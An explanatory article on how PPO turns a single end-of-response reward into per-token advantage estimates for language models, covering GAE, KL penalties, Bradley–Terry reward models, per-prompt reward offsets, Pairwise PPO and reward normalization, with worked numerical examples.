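# Sparse and delayed rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and their effect on advantage estimates

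## How does PPO turn a reward into an update for each token?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or program scores the outcome, and an algorithm makes the choices that led to good outcomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already continue text fluently, to push the model towards responses that people prefer or that pass a check. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, but it usually receives a single score for the whole response after the last token. The algorithm still has to adjust the probability of every token, so it needs to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better or worse the token was than what the model would usually have written at that point. Advantage estimates based only on one late score tend to be noisy, biased, or both.

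*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm used in most early reinforcement learning work on language models, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. PPO is a good example for studying sparse and delayed rewards because it computes a separate advantage for each token, and we can inspect every step of that computation.

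### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. For text, the state $s_t$ is the prefix (the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$), and the action is the next token $y_t$. The policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the language model, which has weights $\theta$ and gives each possible next token a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. For the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, each action was a choice among 50,257 tokens.

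The new state is the old prefix plus the chosen token, so the transitions are known and deterministic. The episode ends when the model generates a special end token or reaches a length limit. A rollout is one complete sampled response.

We can also treat the whole response as one action. The model sees a prompt, produces a response and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. This setup is called a contextual bandit. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe their training environment this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, although they use PPO. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, that many implementations treat the entire completion as a single action.

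The two descriptions agree on what the training should maximise, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The two views differ in how an algorithm can use a score. Treating the response as one action applies the same multiplier to every token, while treating each token as an action allows each to have its own. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) favours the whole-response view, arguing that token-wise updates require PPO to learn an extra network and then spread one score over many tokens. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) favours the token-level view, arguing that PPO is an algorithm for multi-step problems and that treating the response as one action discards structure it could exploit. Whether separate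 multipliers are worth having is an empirical question, because it depends on whether they can be estimated well enough.

### From human feedback to a reward at every token

Training from human feedback usually runs in three stages, and InstructGPT is the standard example. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labelers. In the first stage, the labelers wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs a single number. In the third stage, PPO trained the language model to get high scores from the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts without human labels. For tasks such as mathematics, a developer can replace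 the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the answer, and the third stage works the same way.

PPO expects a reward at every step, and the reward model supplies one per response. Implementations bridge the gap with a simple rule. Write $R(x,y)$ for the final reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The reward at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

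$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & t < T \\[2ex] R(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})} & t = T \end{cases}$$

The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It lowers the reward when the policy drifts from the reference. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the reference gives it 0.2, the penalty lowers that token's reward by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. The term slightly raises the reward for a token that the policy has made less likely than the reference, but it never raises the reward on average over the policy's own choices. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty for two general reasons, to keep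 the policy's choices varied and to keep responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid.

Without discounting, the per-token penalties sum to $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the whole response, so the total reward is $R(x,y) - \beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses this reward for an entire summary. Spreading the penalty over the tokens changes when it arrives but not its total.

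A rollout of 1,000 tokens therefore has about 1,000 nonzero rewards, so the reward is dense in a literal sense. But 999 of them measure only distance from the reference model, not whether the answer was good. The task reward is zero at every token except the last. Zhong and colleagues point out that widely used open-source implementations, including OpenRLHF and TRL, split the task reward and the reference-model penalty this way.

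### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

The value of a prefix is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \;\middle|\; s_t\right]$$

If the final reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and we ignore the KL penalty, the value is the probability that a response with this beginning will be right. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Stiennon et al. and Ziegler et al. both set it to 1, so rewards are not shrunk.

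Let $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$ be the same expectation with the next token fixed to $y_t$. The advantage is the difference:

$$A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

A token's advantage is positive if the token is better than the policy's average choice at that prefix, and negative if it is worse. The advantages of all possible tokens at a prefix, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero.

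The link from these quantities to the model's weights is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises the expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely, and the number $\Psi_t$ sets how far to move along it, forwards or backwards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by starting from the expected reward, which is the sum of probability times reward over all possible rollouts. This sum is infeasible to compute. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of this sum can be written as an average over rollouts,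 which a sample can approximate. The logarithm of a rollout's probability then splits into one term per token plus terms for the prompt and the transitions. The prompt and transition terms do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradients are zero.

Several choices of $\Psi_t$ give the same gradient on average. The simplest is the total reward of the rollout, which gives every token the same weight. Since a token cannot affect rewards that came before it, $\Psi_t$ can leave those out. This removes a lot of irrelevant noise when rewards arrive throughout an episode, but almost none when the only task reward comes at the end. In that case, the earlier KL penalties drop out, but the task reward stays in the sum for every token.

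The next refinement is to subtract a baseline, any quantity $b(s_t)$ that depends on the prefix and not on the token chosen there. This leaves the expected update unchanged, for a reason that fits on one line:

$$\sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\, b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The natural baseline is the value, and subtracting it turns $\Psi_t$ into an estimate of the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance of any choice of $\Psi_t$. With the value subtracted, the update no longer raises the probability of every token in every response to an easy prompt merely because almost all of those responses succeed.

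Nobody knows the true value, so PPO trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to predict it from the prefix. Unlike the reward model, which scores a finished response, the value model predicts the outcome of an unfinished one. Stiennon and colleagues started it from the reward model's weights but kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because otherwise its updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Ouyang and colleagues also started it from the reward model, which they kept at 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. They had found that training reward models of the larger size could be unstable, which made those models less suitable as a value function.

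### Blending predictions with the observed reward

Given a value model $V$, the temporal-difference error at token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with the value after the last token set to zero. It measures how much the outlook changed when the model wrote one token, plus whatever reward arrived on the spot. In the middle of a response, leaving the KL penalty aside, it is simply the new prediction minus the old one. At the last token it is the final reward minus the last prediction.

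In text generation, the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix, so if the value model $V$ were exact, $\delta_t$ would equal the advantage of that token. Any error in $\delta_t$ therefore comes from $V$ being a trained approximation. In most other reinforcement learning problems, $\delta_t$ is a noisy estimate of the advantage even when the value model is perfect, because the next state is partly random.

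Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), the method from the 2015 paper, hedges against that by adding up later temporal-difference errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

Implementations compute the advantages backwards from the last token, using $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the value model's predictions and how much on the rewards actually received.

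At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just $\delta_t$, which compares two neighbouring predictions and ignores how the response ended unless token $t$ is the last one. It varies little between rollouts but is biased whenever the value model is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ with $\gamma = 1$, each prediction between the token and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these predictions cancel. Leaving out the KL penalty, the estimate is then $\hat{A}_t = R(x,y) - V(s_t)$, the observed final reward minus a baseline. It doesn't bias the policy gradient, however inaccurate the value model is, because $V(s_t)$ serves only as a baseline. Its variance is high because the final reward depends on every token sampled after $t$.

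Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance, because more samples average out variance, whereas a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however much data it has. They also note that $\lambda$ below 1 distorts the gradient only to the extent that the value model is inaccurate, while $\gamma$ below 1 distorts it even when the value model is perfect. For language models, Shen and colleagues justify $\gamma = 1$ on the grounds that every response ends, though they add that several implementations keep $\gamma$ slightly below 1 inside the GAE sum to reduce variance on long sequences.

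### A worked example with four tokens

For example, suppose a four-token response ends in a correct answer and receives a final reward of 1. This example uses $\gamma = 1$ and leaves out the KL penalty. The value model predicted 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 before the four tokens, in that order.

| Token | Predicted value before it | Temporal-difference error (also the advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
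|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.461 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The backward rule gives the values in the λ = 0.95 column. Token 4 gets 0.1, token 3 gets 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.195, token 2 gets 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.195 ≈ 0.485, and token 1 gets 0 + 0.95 × 0.485 ≈ 0.461.

The value model predicted 0.5 both before and after the first token was written, so by its estimate the token made no difference. At λ = 1 the token still receives an advantage of 0.5, which comes entirely from what came later (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1). The second token, which raised the prediction by 0.3, receives the same advantage, so PPO will make both tokens more likely by the same multiplier.

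Whether this is a mistake depends on the value model. If its predictions are exact, the first token's true advantage is 0, the λ = 0 column is correct in every row, and the 0.5 at λ = 1 comes from luck in later tokens. Half of all responses that continue from this first token will fail, and in each of those the token will receive −0.5. The λ = 1 estimate is therefore right on average over many rollouts but wrong in every one. But suppose the first token was decisive, for example because it set the right method for the problem, and the value model's prediction did not reflect this. Then at λ = 0 the credit goes to the second token instead of the first, while at λ = 1 the first token receives its share.

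Wu and colleagues write that GAE reallocates the single reward across all tokens, a common description that fits its purpose but not its arithmetic. At λ = 1, each token in the example receives the whole reward of 1, minus its own baseline, rather than a share of it, so the four advantages add up to 1.3. At λ = 0, they add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the first prediction.

### Clipping the update

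Generating rollouts is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over every batch of 512 or 1,024 rollouts, over two million rollouts in all. After the first step, however, the policy in training is no longer the policy that wrote the text. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

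where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the weights that generated the batch, and it maximises the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and 0.2 is a typical value for $\epsilon$. With that value, once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further on this batch does not improve the objective.

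The second token above has an advantage of 0.5 at λ = 1. If its ratio has reached 1.3, the unclipped product is 0.65 and the clipped product is 0.6. The minimum is 0.6, a constant, so the gradient for that token is zero. If other updates have instead lowered the ratio to 0.7, the products are 0.35 and 0.4. The minimum is then the unclipped 0.35, so the gradient still raises the token's probability. Taking the minimum therefore removes the incentive to move further in the favoured direction, but still lets PPO correct a change in the wrong direction. For a negative advantage, these directions are reversed.

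Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. When they reused each batch of data, the average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39, worse than acting at random, with neither clipping nor a penalty.

Clipping affects the size of updates, but it does not correct the advantages. At the start of each round, the probability ratio is exactly 1 for every token, so the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one, and an advantage with the wrong sign pushes the token's probability in the wrong direction. Later passes over the batch do not correct the error, because PPO, as Shen and colleagues describe it, computes the advantages once per batch and then holds them fixed.

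PPO also trains the value model in the same round, minimising the squared difference between its prediction for each prefix and a target, which is $\hat{A}_t$ plus the old prediction. In the four-token example, the target is 1 for all four prefixes at λ = 1, and the targets are about 0.961, 0.985, 0.995 and 1 at λ = 0.95. The single final reward is therefore the evidence for updating the policy and also the only task evidence from which the value model can learn which prefixes are promising.

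### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers on this subject call rewards sparse for at least three reasons. The most common is timing, where the task reward is zero at almost every token. Zhong and colleagues mean this when they write of "sparse, sentence-level rewards". The second is coarseness, where the score takes only a few values, typically right or wrong, so a near miss gets the same score as nonsense. The third is rarity, where the policy hardly ever succeeds, so nearly every rollout earns the same zero. Shen and colleagues use "sparse" for late scores, mention it alongside binary scores, and elsewhere apply it to a scalar too coarse to identify the steps that mattered. They list failed rollouts that provide no gradient as a separate problem.

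Sparse timing, coarse values and rare success often occur together, as when a model attempts very hard mathematics under a verifier, but they can also occur separately. A reward model's score is sparse in time, yet it can take any value on a continuous scale, and every response gets one. On problems that the model solves half the time, a verifier gives a coarse reward, but success is common.

A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others. Scoring a program by the fraction of software tests it passes, instead of as right or wrong, makes the score finer, but the reward still arrives at the last token. Dividing the final reward among the tokens changes its timing, but if the final reward is zero, every token still gets zero. Rare success is a separate problem in PPO. If the policy never solves a prompt and the value model has learned to predict 0 for it, every temporal-difference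 error is 0, so every advantage is 0 at any λ, and the policy learns nothing from the rollout apart from the effect of the KL penalty. The terms are clearest if "sparse" refers only to a reward that is zero at almost every token, and the other problems are called "coarse scores" and "rare success".

Task rewards are sparse when few tokens carry one, and delayed when they come long after the choices that earned them. Schulman and colleagues formalize delay with a response function, which gives the change in expected reward $l$ steps ahead from taking a particular action now. The advantage is the sum of this function over all $l$, discounted by $\gamma$. If a language model receives a single task reward at the end of its response, that reward contributes to a token's sum only where $l$ is the distance from the token to the end. Ziegler and colleagues trained on continuations of 24 tokens. A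 10,000-token chain of reasoning also has one task reward, but that reward is more than 400 times as far from the first token.

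## Why does the reward come only at the end, and what does it measure?

The task reward comes only at the end because few people or programs can judge a response before it is finished. PPO can use a reward at every token, and the KL penalty is applied that way.

### Why people and programs judge whole responses

People are inconsistent when they score text. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers for absolute scores, but the labelers could not reliably make fine distinctions. Experiments on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores, so the team asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) also gives inconsistent scoring as the reason for learning from comparisons, especially in open-ended tasks such as dialogue.

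Rating parts of a response seems harder still. Wu and colleagues write that labelers often struggle to judge anything smaller than a whole response, except perhaps in tasks such as mathematics, where a grader can give partial credit. This assumption is reasonable, but Ziegler and colleagues' finding doesn't test it, because their finding concerns absolute scores, not ratings of tokens.

Comparing whole responses isn't easy either. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among four responses, where guessing gives 25% agreement, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers more closely and used pairs, where guessing gives 50% agreement. Their labelers and researchers agreed 77% of the time.

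The worth of a token also depends on what follows it. Opening a proof with "Suppose the opposite is true" helps only if a contradiction follows, and a labeler who sees only the opening can't tell whether one will. Any score for a prefix must therefore rest on an assumption about the rest of the response. The value function is the average outcome when the policy finishes the response in its usual way. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead gives a prefix the score of its best possible completion. If the policy succeeds from some prefix one time in ten, the value function gives 0.1 and the best-completion score is 1.

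Programs that check responses have a similar limitation, because a software test needs code that runs and an answer checker needs an answer. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses one such verifier on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. If an instruction requires at least 400 words, every shorter prefix of the response fails the check, however good it is so far.

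### How the convention took hold

In the style tasks that Ziegler and colleagues studied in 2019, each score covered only 24 tokens. They needed 5,000 human choices for those tasks and used 60,000 for summarization. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues moved to pairs of summaries, most under 48 tokens, and released 64,832 comparisons. Their reward model scores only entire summaries and gives no reward at intermediate steps, as they mention in a footnote.

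Ouyang and colleagues applied the design to general requests in 2022. Their labelers ranked responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

*Back to Basics* (2024) describes a single score on the end token as the usual form of PPO for language models. One score for 24 tokens discards little information, but developers kept the same design as responses grew to thousands of tokens.

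The design also makes the end token important. Training systems usually cap the length of a response, and a response that hits the cap has no end token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that truncated text is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which makes the scores unpredictable. The book recommends scoring only responses that end properly and giving the others a fixed penalty. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced the summarization work, describes a related problem. Many developers also use the end token as padding, and because the first training stage ignores padding, it ignores the real end token too, so the model never learns to stop.

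### What a comparison measures

Reward models normally rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 to rank competitors from the results of their matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what it assumes about labelers. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed quality $r(x,y)$. A labeler adds a personal bias $b$ to the quality of each response and picks the one with the higher total. The labeler therefore prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ when

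$$b_2 - b_1 < r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability of this event is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' recorded choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a loss to minimise, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other:

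$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

The gap between two scores therefore gives the probability that a labeler would choose one response over the other. A gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The gap measures how much labelers agree, which isn't quite the same as how much better one response is. If two summaries differ only in one spelling mistake that nearly every labeler notices, the gap should be large. It should be zero if one essay is much deeper than another but half the labelers prefer the simpler one.

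Reward models are also trained on few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models played over 26,000 matches each. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but a typical reward-model dataset has $N/2$, because each response appears in one pair. Reward modelling works only because the network learns which features of text labelers like and predicts scores from them, instead of estimating each score separately.

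These predictions can still be fairly good. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

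### Scores at prefixes are untrained by-products

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state into a score. It can produce a score at any token, but the training loss uses only the score at the last one. Training also changes the earlier scores, because all positions share the same weights, but no term in the loss directly trains them to be accurate.

Huang and colleagues print the scores for one summary, written by a policy with 1 billion parameters:

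| Token | Score from the reward model |
|---|---|
| First six tokens | −4.87, −4.47, −5.85, −4.99, −7.04, −6.57 |
| "leave" | −4.63 |
| "me" | −3.93 |
| "alone" | −1.83 |
| "?" | 0.24 |
| End token | 0.65 |

These numbers are probably low until the last few words because the network was trained only on finished summaries and gives low scores to text that stops in the middle. If we read them as values, the summary was terrible until those last few words, and the question mark alone improved it by 2.07. Huang and colleagues found that scores before the end token were almost always negative in every policy and reward model they examined.

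*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) presents a general theorem that a reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses may assign arbitrary rewards to partial ones. This matters for using prefix scores as token rewards and for the common practice of initialising the value model from the reward model.

### The absolute level is also undetermined

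Suppose we add some amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$, with a different amount for each prompt if we like. The loss contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the amount cancels:

$$\big[r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Such comparisons cannot determine $c(x)$, however many are collected. Two reward models may fit the labels equally well even if one scores typical answers to a cooking question at 2 and the other at 7. Sun and colleagues analyse one solution, which is to ask labelers to compare responses to different prompts. The loss then depends on the difference between the two prompts' offsets, so training constrains that difference.

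For example, suppose a batch has two responses to prompt A and two to prompt B, and each pair scores 2 and 1. If we add 5 to both scores for B, the probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response is still σ(1), or 0.73, for both prompts.

| Response | Original score | Score after the shift | Shifted score minus batch mean (4) | Shifted score minus prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
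| A, better | 2 | 2 | −2 | +0.5 |
| A, worse | 1 | 1 | −3 | −0.5 |
| B, better | 2 | 7 | +3 | +0.5 |
| B, worse | 1 | 6 | +2 | −0.5 |

With the batch mean as the baseline, training lowers the probability of both responses to A, including the one labelers prefer, and raises the probability of both responses to B. Using a separate baseline for each prompt cancels the shift.

### Does the undetermined level harm PPO?

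Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if it makes identical updates under any two reward functions that differ only by some $c(x)$. They prove that PPO is not invariant, and they regard this as a source of its instability.

The theorem is correct, but a per-prompt shift can still change individual updates. It drops out of the expected policy gradient because it acts as a baseline with the opposite sign, and baselines drop out for the reason given earlier. Suppose prompt A has only two possible responses, each with probability ½, and consider the log-odds of the better one. Sampling the better response changes the log-odds by half its advantage, and sampling the worse one changes them by minus half its advantage. With the batch-mean baseline held at 4, these changes are −1 and +1.5, which average +0.25. With the per-prompt baseline, both changes are +0.25. The average is the same,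 but the batch-mean baseline moves the log-odds in the wrong direction half the time.

So the harm must come from the ways real training departs from this average, the most obvious being that it uses finite samples. A batch contains only a few of the enormous number of possible responses to a prompt, so lowering the probability of every sampled response shifts probability to responses that nobody has scored.

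PPO's main protection is the value model, which takes the prompt as input and can learn the prompt's reward offset. If all its predictions for prompt B rise by 5 to match the shift, then with $\gamma = 1$ the temporal-difference errors and advantages are the same as before the shift. Wu and colleagues' theorem holds "given the same initialization of V", that is, before the value model has adjusted. Until then, the shift adds $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}c(x)$ to the advantage of token $t$. With λ = 0.95 and a shift of 5, the last token's advantage rises by 5, and that of a token 20 places earlier rises by about 1.8.

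This doesn't cancel on average if responses vary in length. A token that ends the response receives the full shift, while one that continues it receives a reduced shift. An offset that the value model has not yet learned therefore favours stopping early if it is positive and continuing if it is negative. At λ = 1, every token receives the full shift, so the offset adds noise but no bias.

Normalization can do more lasting damage. Many implementations divide rewards by their standard deviation across the batch, which in the example rises from 0.5 before the shift to about 2.55 after it. The labelers determined only the gap between the better and the worse response, and after normalization the shift shrinks that gap from 2 to 0.39. If the KL penalty stays the same size, it becomes about five times as strong relative to the preference.

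Clipping rewards can remove the preference entirely. If an implementation caps rewards at 5, both responses to B receive 5. PPO's clipping of probability ratios matters less, but it also breaks the cancellation, because an offset can change the sign of an advantage, and after the first gradient step that sign determines which updates PPO cuts off.

A fixed penalty for truncated responses causes a further problem that more samples can't fix. Suppose every truncated response receives a reward of −1. On a prompt where finished responses score about 2, a truncated response scores about 3 lower. If the offset for another prompt puts finished responses at −4, a truncated response scores 3 higher. The offset shifts the scores of finished responses but not truncated ones, so it no longer acts as a baseline.

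### Pairwise PPO

Wu and colleagues propose an algorithm, Pairwise PPO or P3O, that removes the offset by construction. It samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards. They start from the policy gradient with the policy's average reward as the baseline, and replace that average with the reward of a second sample. At the start of a round, before any probabilities have changed, the update for one pair is

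$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

In the example, this weights the two responses by +0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, whatever the shift. The result is the same as using the pair's mean reward as the baseline, so P3O uses the same kind of group baseline as later methods, with a group of two. P3O treats each response as a single action and needs no value model or GAE. Wu and colleagues found that clipping the relative probability of the two responses jointly was more stable than clipping each response separately.

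The P3O experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts, with a policy of 6 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data, with policies of 1 and 6 billion. The reward models had 6 billion parameters. The main measure was the reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the starting policy. On dialogue, P3O's reward was 0.1 to 0.3 higher than PPO's at both policy sizes. On summaries, P3O reached almost the same top reward as the best method while staying closer to the starting policy.

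The team also asked GPT-4 to compare dialogue responses from each method's highest-reward checkpoint. GPT-4 preferred P3O to PPO in 57.0% of cases, and to the starting model in 69.3%. These checkpoints differed in other ways:

| | P3O | PPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.302 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
| KL divergence per response | 9.83 | 7.02 | 0 |
| Mean length in tokens | 80 | 109 | 113 |

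The comparison was fair to PPO in some respects. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for P3O, and they doubled PPO's batch so that both methods saw the same number of responses. But the comparison doesn't show that the offset made PPO perform worse, because P3O simultaneously changes the baseline, removes the value model and treats the response as one action. A direct test would train PPO twice, once with the original reward and once with a known $c(x)$ added. The team's ablations varied clipping and the KL penalty instead.

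The other baseline suggests that invariance isn't the whole explanation. It was an online version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs and is also unaffected by per-prompt shifts. On the summaries, its KL divergence was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward.

### How large are the offsets in practice?

The loss doesn't determine the offset $c(x)$, but every trained network still ends up with one for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, the share was between 34% and 64%. For human ratings of the same responses, it was about zero. The worked example exaggerates the effect, since about 96% of its variance lies between prompts,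 but offsets as large as the differences within a prompt are common.

These levels are partly informative. The study mainly tested how well a reward model selects training data from responses to many different prompts. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, the team kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. When they used raw scores, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33 across the six models, against 2.83 for a random choice. Then the team subtracted from each score the average score of twelve separate responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33.

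Three of the six had trained on pairwise preferences, and they lost between 0.15 and 0.33. Wu and colleagues concluded from the shift invariance that people should avoid comparing scores across prompts. The training loss does not ensure that such comparisons are reliable, but they were useful here. Features that a network learns from comparing answers to the same prompt, such as completeness, probably also help predict which prompts received good answers.

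Ratings can directly train the level of a reward model's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on groups of four rated responses. Some learned to match each prompt's average rating, while others learned only the differences within the prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models that learned only differences ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But the models that learned to match the average chose responses that were rated 0.118 points higher.

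A prompt's average is useful for selecting data, because someone can drop a prompt whose answers are all poor. But this doesn't mean that subtracting the average is bad for reinforcement learning. A policy can't choose its prompts, and the average gets in the way when the goal is to improve the response to a given prompt. The study did not train any model with PPO, and a preliminary fine-tuning comparison found no difference between models trained on data selected with and without the subtraction.

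### What reward normalization repairs

OpenAI's early projects all adjusted the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations, and gave as their reason that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the reward model's loss. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source versions of PPO subtract a mean from each score and divide by a standard deviation.

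All of these methods use the same constant for every prompt. This keeps the value model's targets at a reasonable size and gives a fixed truncation penalty roughly the effect the developer intended. Average reward still differs between prompts, so the value model or a per-prompt baseline has to correct for that.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compares several such adjustments, including scaling the rewards, clipping them, and normalizing the advantages within each small batch. It recommends controlling instability at the level of the reward, because the adjustments should in theory have similar effects. For per-prompt offsets, though, the order matters. Normalizing raw rewards shrinks the preference, as in the example, because the offsets increase the spread that the rewards are divided by. Normalizing advantages after the value model has learned to predict the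 offsets avoids this, since the spread no longer includes them.

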